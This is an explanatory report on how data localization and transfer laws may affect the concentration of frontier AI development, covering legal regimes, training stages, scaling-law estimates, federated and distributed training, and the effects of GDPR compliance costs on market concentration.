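# Data localization laws and the concentration of frontier AI development

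## What do data localization laws require, and how concentrated is frontier AI?

A data localization law requires companies or public bodies to store or process certain data inside the country, whether or not copies may leave. More countries have transfer rules, which let personal or other data go abroad only on stated conditions, such as a contract with the recipient or a regulator's permission. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) cites a count of 172 countries and autonomous regions that had some restriction on sending personal data abroad by 2024. Privacy is the usual reason, but tax and banking supervisors also want access to records, security services want to keep sensitive files from their foreign counterparts, and some governments hope that data held at home will support a domestic technology industry.

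Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of mostly American companies build them, and each model requires enormous amounts of data and computing power. Data localization laws govern where some of that data may be stored and so, indirectly, where some of the computers must be located. The laws could therefore affect who can build frontier models, though people disagree about the direction of the effect.

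### The forms the laws take

The most careful catalogue comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that does economic research for its members. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023) found 96 localization measures in force across 40 countries in early 2023. It counted only explicit requirements about where data is located. Other writers also count rules on transferring data abroad, reasoning that a firm that finds exporting data too troublesome will keep it at home anyway, so totals from different authors often aren't comparable.

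The mildest form of data localization is mirroring, which requires a company to keep one copy of its data in the country but lets it send another anywhere. *Data Flows and Data Localisation*, by the Indian research institute ICRIER, explains that the home copy can be updated along with the original or refreshed from time to time. Mirroring rules mostly cover business accounts and telecommunications records. Sweden's Accounting Act, an example from Del Giovane and colleagues, requires firms to keep accounting information in Sweden for seven years so that inspectors can access it. A rule like this means some extra storage for an AI developer, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using the data.

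Other laws require data to be both stored and processed locally, with listed exceptions. Australia's law on electronic health records, for example, requires the records to stay in Australia, but patients and registered healthcare providers can open them from overseas, and the system's operator may take records abroad if they contain no personal or identifying information. The second exception matters for AI because researchers can often train a model on medical records without names. The OECD's *Trade and Cross-Border Data Flows* describes an intermediate version, in which a company may process the data abroad but must then bring it home and may not store it anywhere else.

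Conditional transfer rules limit when data can be sent abroad but do not require it to be kept in any particular place. The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data in every sector. A company can send this data freely to any country that the European Commission has officially found to protect personal data well enough, a finding called an adequacy decision. For other destinations, the company needs safeguards, usually standard contractual clauses (ready-made terms that bind the recipient) or binding corporate rules (a code that a multinational applies to all its own affiliates). Consent can also justify a transfer in specific situations, but not routine exports.

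The strictest laws are outright bans, which require data to be stored and processed in the country and let it leave, if ever, only by special permission. India applies such a ban to payment data. China applies one to operators of critical infrastructure, who must keep personal information and "important data" in the country. Important data includes anything that could endanger national security, the running of the economy, social stability or public health. More than two-thirds of the measures that Del Giovane and colleagues found were bans of this kind. They made up 91% of the measures in countries outside the OECD, compared with 35% in OECD countries. Every non-OECD measure in their catalogue that covered financial, government or telecommunications data was a ban.

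Of these measures, 14% cover personal data, 13% business records, 13% financial data, 12% public-sector data and 11% telecommunications data. Only 4% cover health data, though those rules tend to be strict. A few governments have relaxed their localization requirements. Denmark dropped the local storage rule in its bookkeeping law in 2015 and now requires only that the authorities can access the accounts, wherever the company keeps them.

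### A seven-level scale for transfer rules

The OECD created a scale from 0 to 6 for rules on data transfers, with higher scores meaning that a company faces more obstacles to exporting data lawfully. In a study of where companies build data centres, Kässi and Lehdonvirta used the scale to score the main privacy law of each of the 158 countries in their sample. The examples below come from their study.

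| Level | What a company must do before sending personal data abroad | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; no rule covers transfers | United States |
| 1 | Nothing in advance, but it answers for later misuse | India |
| 2 | Judge for itself whether the recipient protects the data adequately, or rely on consent or a contract | Australia |
| 3 | Check whether a public authority has declared the destination adequate; if not, use consent or an approved contract | Japan |
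| 4 | As at level 3, and also ensure that the recipient follows the home country's rules, with continuing liability | European Union |
| 5 | Send freely to adequate countries; obtain a regulator's approval for any other | Russia |
| 6 | Obtain approval for every transfer, or store the data at home | China |

Level 4 is more demanding than level 3 because a company must keep monitoring what the foreign recipient does with the data, rather than just sign the right contract. By the end of 2024, 71 of the 158 countries had reached level 4 or higher.

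A country's level describes little beyond its general privacy law, and the OECD warns against using the scale to judge countries as a whole. For example, India is at level 1 because its 2023 privacy act allows personal data to be sent abroad by default, though the government can blacklist destinations. Yet India's rule on payment data is among the strictest in the world. The United States is at level 0 because its rating is based on the Privacy Act of 1974, which applies only to federal agencies.

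The levels are also approximate. Kässi and Lehdonvirta had an AI model read each law and assign the level. A human reviewer agreed with the model on all 20 laws in a random sample, but when the researchers reworded the instructions, the model gave the same level to 85% of laws under one rewording and 71% under another. A one-level gap between two countries is therefore weak evidence that their laws differ in strictness. The scale does not measure enforcement, which hardly exists in some countries.

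### Which stages of AI development the laws reach

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. The developer trains the model on trillions of words, along with code, images and other data, to predict the next fragment of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. Most of the text comes from public web pages, books and code. Laws about bank or hospital records seldom apply to this material, and people in other countries can already download public web pages. Privacy laws apply to more of it because web pages include people's names. If a law requires a dataset to stay in a country, developers can't use it for pre-training abroad.

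Post-training comes next and shapes the model's behaviour and skills. It uses far less data, much of it proprietary, such as answers written by specialists, ratings of the model's replies, practice problems that a program can mark, and records of how customers use the product. Localization matters more at this stage. For example, a developer that wants a model to detect payment fraud in India may need transaction records that cannot leave India. It can train inside the country, work through a local partner that holds the records, or go without them. Because post-training uses little data, it may well be feasible inside the country even where pre-training would not be.

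Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Every request contains data, perhaps a patient's notes or a draft contract, and if the law confines that data to the country, the model has to run there too. Cloud companies sell this as data residency, a commitment to keep a customer's data in a chosen country. The supplier needs chips and a copy of the model's parameters in the country, but it does not need to train anything there. A local firm can offer the same service with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. So the laws apply most directly to inference, and a country could serve all its AI requests from domestic machines without having any developer that can build a frontier model. The main link to development is indirect, through the use of usage records in post-training.

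### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms, or a few countries, account for frontier models, computing power or sales. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. Squaring gives big firms extra weight, so the index rises when a large firm takes customers from a small one, even if the number of firms stays the same.

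Whether localization concentrates AI depends on which market one measures. Suppose two countries of equal size form one open market, in which firm A has 60% of sales and firm B has 40%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, is 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200. If customers in both countries divide the same way, each national market also scores 5,200. If each country then admits only its own firm, each firm has half of world sales, and the world index falls to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000. Each national index rises to 10,000, because customers in each country now face a monopoly.

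The small fall in the world figure also depends on the countries being equal. If A's home country makes up four-fifths of world sales, closing the borders gives 6,400 + 400 = 6,800, and concentration rises on both measures. This version is more realistic for a small country that closes itself off from a large one, because real countries are very unequal.

Another difficulty with AI is that shares of sales don't measure quality. A protected firm can hold its entire home market with a model two years behind the best. Judging the frontier therefore also requires measuring how far a country's best model is behind the leader.

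### The frontier in late 2026

By that measure the United States leads and China is close. The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a composite of benchmark tests from the firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

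These lags change over time. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. An average is steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, uses a different index and finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by a mean of four months since January 2026. Both figures probably understate the true gap, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

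The ranking by firm is just as concentrated at the top. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on another Artificial Analysis index and open-weight models held the next four. The newsletter Interconnects AI counts four substantive providers of closed models and describes the open-weight field as far more crowded. Developers anywhere can build on those open-weight models, which are a few months behind the leaders, without paying for pre-training.

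Computing power is harder to divide by country, and the figures are older. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15% (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). A chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), based on Epoch AI data, gives the same two figures and puts the European Union below 5%. China's share is about 11% when measured in gigawatts of electrical power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Computing power used for training is even more concentrated. The United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in a chart that the writer Dror Poleg made from Epoch AI's database in August 2026, though that database covers only models its compilers judged notable.

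Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It calls them hyperscalers, the usual word for the few companies that run cloud data centres at global scale. If the five held equal shares, they would contribute about 1,000 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the minimum for a combined 71%. National shares of 75% and 15% contribute 5,850. The two figures rest on different data, but they show that measured concentration depends heavily on whether shares are counted by firm or by country.

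Most frontier developers also do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their capacity, and a good deal of the world's AI computing power goes to neither company. For localization, the difference between who owns chips and where they are matters even more. A Microsoft data centre in India adds to India's share of computing power when measured by location and to America's when measured by ownership. A law that requires local processing can therefore raise India's share by location without changing America's share by ownership.

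Of the two leading countries, the United States is at level 0 of the transfer scale and China is at level 6. Strict rules therefore seem neither to prevent a country from building frontier models nor to be necessary for it.

### Three claims, and the lack of a direct test

The first claim about localization laws is that they fragment training data. If records have to stay in the countries where they originate, no developer can train on all of them together, and every model is somewhat worse than it could have been. Fragmentation would raise concentration only if some developers could still combine data from many countries while their rivals could not.

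The second claim is that the laws entrench incumbents, the firms that already have large shares of the market for AI models or cloud computing. Legal advice, duplicate servers and dealings with a dozen regulators cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the largest companies pay the least per customer. If that is right, the biggest firms' market shares should grow after countries tighten their rules, and grow most where the rules are hardest to satisfy.

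The third claim is that localization helps regional developers by steering local demand and local data towards them, which is the hope behind using it as industrial policy. If this worked, it would reduce concentration by country, but it could also leave customers at home with fewer suppliers, as in the example of the two closed markets. All three claims could be true at once, in different countries or at different stages of AI development.

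No study directly measures the effect of these laws on frontier AI. Evidence of their effects on the economy in general was also sparse until recently. *A preliminary mapping of data localisation measures* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Casalini and Porras, 2022) found "very little empirical evidence" of economic or social effects. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (Andrenelli, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025), a joint report of the OECD and the World Trade Organization, does not claim to measure the effects of today's rules precisely and models hypothetical rules instead. In the harshest scenario Andrenelli and colleagues presented in February 2026, every economy keeps all its data at home and bans transfers, and real GDP falls by 4.6%. That estimate covers trade and the cost of managing data, but the model does not include AI developers.

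Kässi and Lehdonvirta's work on data centres comes closest to testing the physical side, but it does not extend to frontier AI for two reasons. Their records do not show whether global cloud companies or small domestic operators built the new sites. Their model also treats all computing as alike, although frontier training needs specialized chips that export controls keep out of some countries. They point out that a country can gain data centres under a strict law and still depend on foreign frontier computing about as much as before.

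## Do these laws split up the data that models are trained on?

Localization laws and transfer rules have little effect on the public text that makes up most of a pre-training corpus. They place much tighter limits on hospital files, bank records and other data that a developer can get only from whoever holds it. Fragmentation is therefore a bigger problem for specialized post-training than for building a general-purpose model. Researchers have begun to work around it by sending the model to where the data is stored.

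### Location, permission and copyright

People often blame localization for limits that come from other laws. If a developer in Tokyo wanted to train a model on letters from a French hospital, the GDPR's transfer rules would let the letters go there without further safeguards, because the EU has an adequacy decision for Japan. The developer would still need a legal ground for training on them, and it would need the same ground if it trained the model in Paris.

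A legal ground for training on personal data can be hard to find, as Hacker (2026) explains in *AI in EU Law*. A developer that can't get everyone's consent usually relies on "legitimate interest". The developer must have a legitimate aim and need the data to achieve it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that aim. Information about health, religion or ethnic origin requires a specific exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, which contains no general balancing test. The EU's Court of Justice applies Article 9 even to data that merely allow someone to work out a person's health or religion, and any large web corpus contains some of these data. Hacker concludes that unless the EU adds an exemption, companies can hardly train models there lawfully for most commercial purposes. A German appeals court took a more lenient view in a case about Meta.

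Copyright law could split training data along national lines even without localization laws. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out. Courts disagree about whether a trained model itself contains copies of the works it learned from. In late 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model does not contain copies of its training pictures, while a Munich court held that OpenAI's models do contain the song lyrics they had memorized. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to respect European opt-outs, even if they trained the model elsewhere. Hacker warns that if the United States, India and China each applied their own copyright rules to models trained abroad, developers would face conflicting requirements.

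A developer can comply with a localization law by training its models in the country where the data is stored, but this does not give it permission to train on the data or resolve copyright issues.

### What the rules reach, source by source

If Indonesian law required a newspaper to store its archive in Indonesia, the newspaper could comply fully and a crawler in Virginia could still copy its articles, because a web server sends pages to almost any computer that requests them. Many developers don't need to crawl, because they can download existing collections such as FineWeb and DCLM. A government could stop this crawling only by blocking foreign visitors or persuading publishers to put their pages behind logins. China's developers can copy the foreign web even while Chinese law keeps certain records in China.

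Developers can hardly sort the large amount of personal data on web pages by country, though privacy laws cover it in principle. A French-language page on an American server might describe a Senegalese footballer who plays in Belgium. The page's language and server would point to France and the United States, and the text may never mention the player's nationality. The laws also use different criteria. The GDPR can cover anyone in the EU, whatever their citizenship, while Russia's localization law refers to Russian citizens.

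Developers could in theory build a separate corpus, and so a separate model, for each legal regime. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls this "early forking": a company changes a basic feature of a product early in development and then has to maintain two versions. The paper argues that when forking is expensive, companies tend to sell one compliant version everywhere. It was written about the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal, but pre-training is among the earliest and most expensive stages at which to fork a model. A strict rule is therefore more likely to make a developer drop some material from its only model than to make it train separate national models.

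Users' conversations with chatbots are more private than web pages, yet transfer rules may not cover them either. When someone in Europe types a question into the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the text goes straight to servers in China. Several European regulators called this a transfer without adequate safeguards. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, considers that a legal mistake. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, the GDPR's chapter on transfers does not cover data that a foreign company collects directly, because no one in Europe passes the data on. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* notes that these guidelines are not formally binding, although they influence enforcement.

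Europe's data transfer rules apply to a foreign company that collects data through a European subsidiary and sends it to headquarters, but not to a company with no presence in Europe. The second company must still have a legal ground for using the data, inform its users and keep their data secure. South Korea's regulator obtained more changes from DeepSeek than European regulators did. DeepSeek suspended its service in South Korea, let users opt out of having their data used for training, stopped sending data to a Chinese affiliate of another firm, and resumed service within ten weeks.

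Access to licensed text, such as a publisher's archive, depends mostly on contract and copyright. Few localization laws cover books or news, so a publisher that wants to sell can usually deliver a copy to any country. The rules for company records vary more. The most common rules on accounts require only that a copy stay in the country, so a company can send another copy to a developer abroad. Most company records are kept from developers anyway because they are confidential. Localization becomes the main obstacle when a company wants to share its files but operates in several countries. For example, a manufacturer may want to train one maintenance model on logs from all its plants, including one in China, where some of those logs may count as "important data".

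Data localization laws have the most effect on health and financial records. Web crawlers cannot collect these records, so a hospital or bank has to send them, and a law can stop the sender because it is inside the country and could lose its licence. The localization laws that cover such records also tend to be strict. Australia makes an exception for health records without identifying details, but a rare disease and a small town can be enough to identify a patient without a name.

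Synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for use in training, may be an attractive substitute for restricted data. A developer can produce it anywhere, and localization laws don't apply if no restricted record went into it. A hospital could also generate artificial patient letters in its own country and export those. Privacy law would still cover the letters if someone could use them to identify a real patient, and someone might still be able to. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), guidance from the French data protection regulator, lists the ability to generate data similar to the training data as one warning sign that a model has stored personal information.

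### How much a missing slice of text would cost

If a law did remove some text from pre-training, a scaling law gives a rough idea of the damage. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss: its average error in guessing the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

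L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' constants did not fit their own data. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published paper made the fit worse. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

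Fifteen trillion tokens is a realistic amount of text for a large model. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open run on 18 trillion, and Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on more than 30 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. At 15 trillion the data term is

2085.43 / (15 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0316

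The same calculation with less text, and with the original constants for comparison, gives:

| Training tokens | Data term, refitted constants | Data term, original constants |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.0316 | 0.0724 |
| 13.5 trillion (10% lost) | 0.0328 | 0.0746 |
| 7.5 trillion (half lost) | 0.0407 | 0.0882 |

With the refitted constants, removing a tenth of the text adds 0.0012 to the loss, and removing half adds 0.0091. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the formula predicts a total loss of about 1.893 with all the text, so removing even half raises it by only 0.5%. That increase is equivalent to the model's uncertainty about the next token rising from about 6.64 equally likely options to 6.70.

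The developer could also make up for lost text by training a bigger model. Adding about 8% more parameters would offset losing a tenth of the text, and nearly doubling the number of parameters would offset losing half. Training would cost roughly the same, because the computing required depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, but the larger model would cost more to run. No country's localization law comes close to removing a tenth of the public text that developers use, so the effect on models' general ability should be tiny.

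The exact figures are unreliable. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest run used 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the amount here, and the standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of B's value. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), the formula's error on runs far outside the fitted range was about six times that of a newer formula, although the two did about equally well when fitted to a fuller set of runs. The constants also depend on the training text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a data exponent of 0.874 for models trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks and articles. With that exponent, losing half the data would raise the data term by 83% instead of 29%.

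A more serious limit is that the formula treats all tokens alike. If a language supplied 15 billion of the 15 trillion tokens, or 0.1%, and 90% of its text disappeared, the total would fall by 0.09% and the predicted loss would rise by about 0.00001. If a model had to learn the language from its own text alone, the data term would rise from 0.40 to 0.92 with the same constants. The true damage lies between these two estimates, because models carry over much of what they learn in one language to another. The formula would similarly understate the harm to a developer that lost every cancer record or every payment dispute.

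Developers value some tokens more than others. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, then on 14.2 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. They saved this mixture, 1.3% of the total, for the end because of its quality. Earlier work cited by Besiroglu and colleagues found that better data also shift the ideal balance towards larger models and fewer tokens. Developers can train on scarce material several times, although the model learns less from each pass. They need a copy of the material to use it in any of these ways.

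### Training on data that cannot move

Where records can't travel, the model can go to them. In federated learning, the usual name for this, training runs in rounds:

1. A coordinator sends the model's current parameters to every site, say five hospitals in five countries.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a set number of steps.
3. Each hospital subtracts its new parameters from the ones it received and sends back the difference, called an update.
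4. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts another round.

If θ stands for the shared parameters and θᵣ for the parameters that hospital r ends up with, its update is Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. With R hospitals, the new shared model is

θ − η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R)/R

where η sets how far to move. When η is 1, the new model is simply the average of the hospitals' models. The patient records never leave the buildings, although something computed from them does.

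Ordinary training exchanges updates after every batch of text, which is impractical over slow connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a 671-billion-parameter model would take about 5,000 years to train this way over home internet lines. A method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo lets each site take up to 500 steps between exchanges, with only a small drop in quality that grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing about a third of the computing power, which might be acceptable for a project spread across eight countries.

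Lidin and colleagues also shrank the updates. Each site trained for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each. It kept a running record of what it had left out and added it to later updates. Together, these methods made each message more than 146 times smaller.

Institutions also hold different kinds of data, a problem those savings don't solve. One hospital may write in Bulgarian and another in French, or one may treat children and another mostly old people, so their updates can pull the shared model in conflicting directions. In *Worldwide Federated Training of Language Models*, Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2024) let groups of similar institutions share some layers among themselves while everyone shared the rest. They simulated organizations holding different kinds of English text, and others holding French, Italian, Bulgarian and Ukrainian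 text. Their method outperformed ordinary federated training by up to 1.91 times, but their largest model had only 250 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

*From Pilots to Production* (2026) notes that attackers can also recover training data from shared updates, or work out whether a particular record was in the training set, without seeing the raw files. The standard defence, differential privacy, adds random noise so that no single record can change the result much, but this tends to make the model worse. In Iacob and colleagues' tests, ordinary federated training failed completely once they added the noise, though their own method still worked.

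Most work on sensitive records so far has fine-tuned existing models rather than trained new ones from scratch. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) reports that federated fine-tuning on Sherpa.ai, a commercial federated-learning platform, performed nearly as well as pooling all the data and better than training at any one institution. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) adapts two open-weight 8-billion-parameter models across several medical institutions. One project reviewed in *From Pilots to Production* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model across four US Department of Energy supercomputers. The review adds that the pace of commercial projects depends on how quickly contracts are signed, not on computing power. Five hospitals under five privacy laws would presumably take longer to sign than five in one country.

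Localized records are most useful for fine-tuning, so their modest size is less of a drawback than it seems. A developer can pre-train a large model on public text anywhere and then send it to each hospital for fine-tuning, provided the hospitals have chips that can run it.

### The largest distributed runs

Other groups use the same rounds to pool computers that are far apart, which engineers usually call distributed or decentralized training. These runs are much larger and include pre-training. They show how big a model people can train without putting all the chips in one place.

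| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved nodes |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 20 peers, open to anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes, open to anyone |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 chips in five US data centres |

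The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* reported that INTELLECT-1 was trained on chips on three continents, so crossing borders is no technical barrier. Covenant-72B is the largest finished model trained this way. Orion-100B has more parameters, but Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes it as a test of the system that the company stopped after about two days to save money. It used about 1/700 as much computing as Covenant-72B. The company 0G advertises a distributed framework that reached 107 billion parameters in 2025, but distinguishes this from Covenant's finished, downloadable model.

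Covenant-72B scores 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023, but trails it on some other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the Import AI newsletter, calls it the kind of model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest distributed runs used about a thousandth of the computing used for the biggest models, and Covenant-72B falls within the range it gave. The computing used in distributed runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI still doubts that distributed runs will catch up this decade, because their organizers would struggle to gather enough chips.

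None of these models was trained on data that couldn't be moved. Covenant's participants downloaded public web text from shared storage. The organizers checked for cheating by testing each participant's update on the text they had assigned to it, which they couldn't do with records they weren't allowed to see. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B are even less suited to training on data that can't be moved. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Pluralis model was split into seven groups of layers, with each group on different machines. Every batch of text passes through all seven, so numbers computed from each document travel between machines throughout the run. This gets around a shortage of large chips, but a hospital that can't export its records is unlikely to want to export numbers computed from them.

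Splitting data between countries may favour the firms that are already largest, since they could still train on all of it. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four separate US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. All of this happened inside one company and one country, but a hyperscaler with data centres in many countries could use the same method on records held in each of them, if local institutions agreed. A smaller rival would first have to find computers in every country.

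### Whether trained weights count as exported personal data

European law doesn't fully support the assumption behind federated training that a model can cross a border when its training data can't. Models sometimes memorize parts of their training data, and a user with the right prompt can extract a name or an address. According to Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, the EDPB states in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

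CNIL explains how a developer should determine whether its model is anonymous or subject to the GDPR. A model designed to give information about people in its training data is always subject to the GDPR. Any other model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, by inspecting its parameters or by querying it, is insignificant. The developer has to consider every method someone might reasonably use, given the cost, the time and the state of the technology.

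The developer first looks for warning signs, such as names or exact birth dates in the training data, duplicated records, unusual individuals, and a large number of parameters for the amount of data. If it finds them, it has to attack its own model to see what data it reveals. CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' locations, medical histories and habits. If only a few patients come from one district, the model's confidence about them might reveal whether they were in the data and whether they have cancer.

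Hacker expects the weights of large language models to count as personal data in many instances, because simple prompts can already extract personal data from them. The argument is probably stronger for a model fine-tuned on patient files, because CNIL lists fine-tuning on personal data as a warning sign in its own right, and models tend to memorize small sets of unusual records first.

If the weights are personal data, sending them from Paris to a company in California looks like a transfer of personal data, which would need the same safeguards as sending the files. This is an inference from the definitions, and CNIL has left guidance on the duties of companies that supply such models for later. The same reasoning could cover the updates that each hospital sends in federated training. It would also cause difficulties for European developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone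 in the world can download. Laws that protect something other than personal data need a different test. China's rules on important data concern national security and the economy, so a model trained on factory logs might still be barred from leaving the country even if no one could be identified from it.

A developer can reduce the problem by keeping the model where the data is and letting outsiders only query it. CNIL accepts that a system with strong enough protection against extraction may fall outside the GDPR even when the model inside it does not, provided the developer has tested it against attacks. Foreign customers could then use what the model learned from French patients without the records or the weights leaving France. But a foreign developer could not merge those weights into its own model, so the knowledge would be available abroad as a service but would not be part of the next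 frontier model.

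## Do compliance costs favour the largest developers?

The claim that localization laws entrench incumbents assumes that compliance costs about the same for companies of any size. Studies of the GDPR mostly support the idea that compliance burdens smaller firms more, though the effects were modest and some faded within a year. But frontier training costs so much that compliance is unlikely to determine who can attempt it. Compliance matters more to the smaller companies that adapt existing models or sell services built on them.

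### Fixed costs and trusted suppliers

If data laws cost every AI company $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, and one with $200 million would spend 10%. If each country's law adds a cost F, a company with revenue R that operates in n countries with such laws spends a share nF/R of its revenue on compliance. Each additional law raises that share more for a company with less revenue.

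Costs like these can also keep a company out of a country. Suppose complying in one country costs $2 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of every dollar of sales after its other expenses. It needs $10 million of sales there to break even. In a market worth $50 million, a leader with a 60% share sells $30 million and stays. Eight rivals with 5% shares sell $2.5 million each and leave. The country's Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 3,800 to 10,000. A domestic company that already keeps its data at home might avoid most of the cost, so the law would mainly drive out smaller foreign suppliers.

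Compliance costs are only partly fixed. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, point out that a data protection officer costs much the same however much data a company holds, but the cost of handling deletion requests and the liability for data leaks grow with the amount of data. Surveys they cite estimate the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and up to $70 million for large ones. The higher figure is about 40 times the lower one, but the largest companies' revenues can be thousands of times those of a small business.

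The GDPR's maximum fine is also a larger share of revenue for small firms. A regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The €20 million limit applies to any company with revenue below €500 million, so a company with revenue of €200 million risks losing a tenth of it. Regulators seldom impose the maximum. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines and found that a quarter were under €2,000, while the largest was €1.2 billion, against Meta. The GDPR also exempts organizations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of how they process data, but only if the processing is occasional, so few AI companies would qualify.

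Customers may also favour large suppliers because they trust those suppliers to comply. Under the GDPR, a website can share liability for what an outside supplier does with its visitors' data. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues suggest in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022) that websites may pick large suppliers because those suppliers have more resources to survive a legal challenge. Sharing data inside one company is also less risky than sharing it between companies, and a firm like Google can ask most internet users once for consent that covers many products. A hospital buying an AI service similarly has to choose a supplier that offers sufficient guarantees of compliance, and it may find a well-known company's guarantees easier to accept.

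### What happened to websites' suppliers

The best evidence that customers turn to large suppliers comes from websites, most of which rely on outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics, video players and other services. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 top websites used before and after the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of vendors for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the top vendors than the others, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

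Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. Among the other vendors, concentration fell by about 6%. Concentration rose by 24% among vendors that probably handled personal data and by 5% among those that probably didn't, as one would expect if the privacy law was the cause. By the end of 2018, however, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared. The changes persisted only in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. This suggests that large vendors keep their advantage only while customers expect enforcement, though a single category isn't enough to establish that.

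Peukert and colleagues followed more websites, over 110,000, from a year before the law took effect until six months after. They could tell which outside companies each site relied on because its pages requested files from those companies' servers. Less popular sites reduced their use of outside services the most. Google also lost some business, but less than its competitors, so its share of all requests rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. This raised Google's contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by about 16 points, from 881 to 897.

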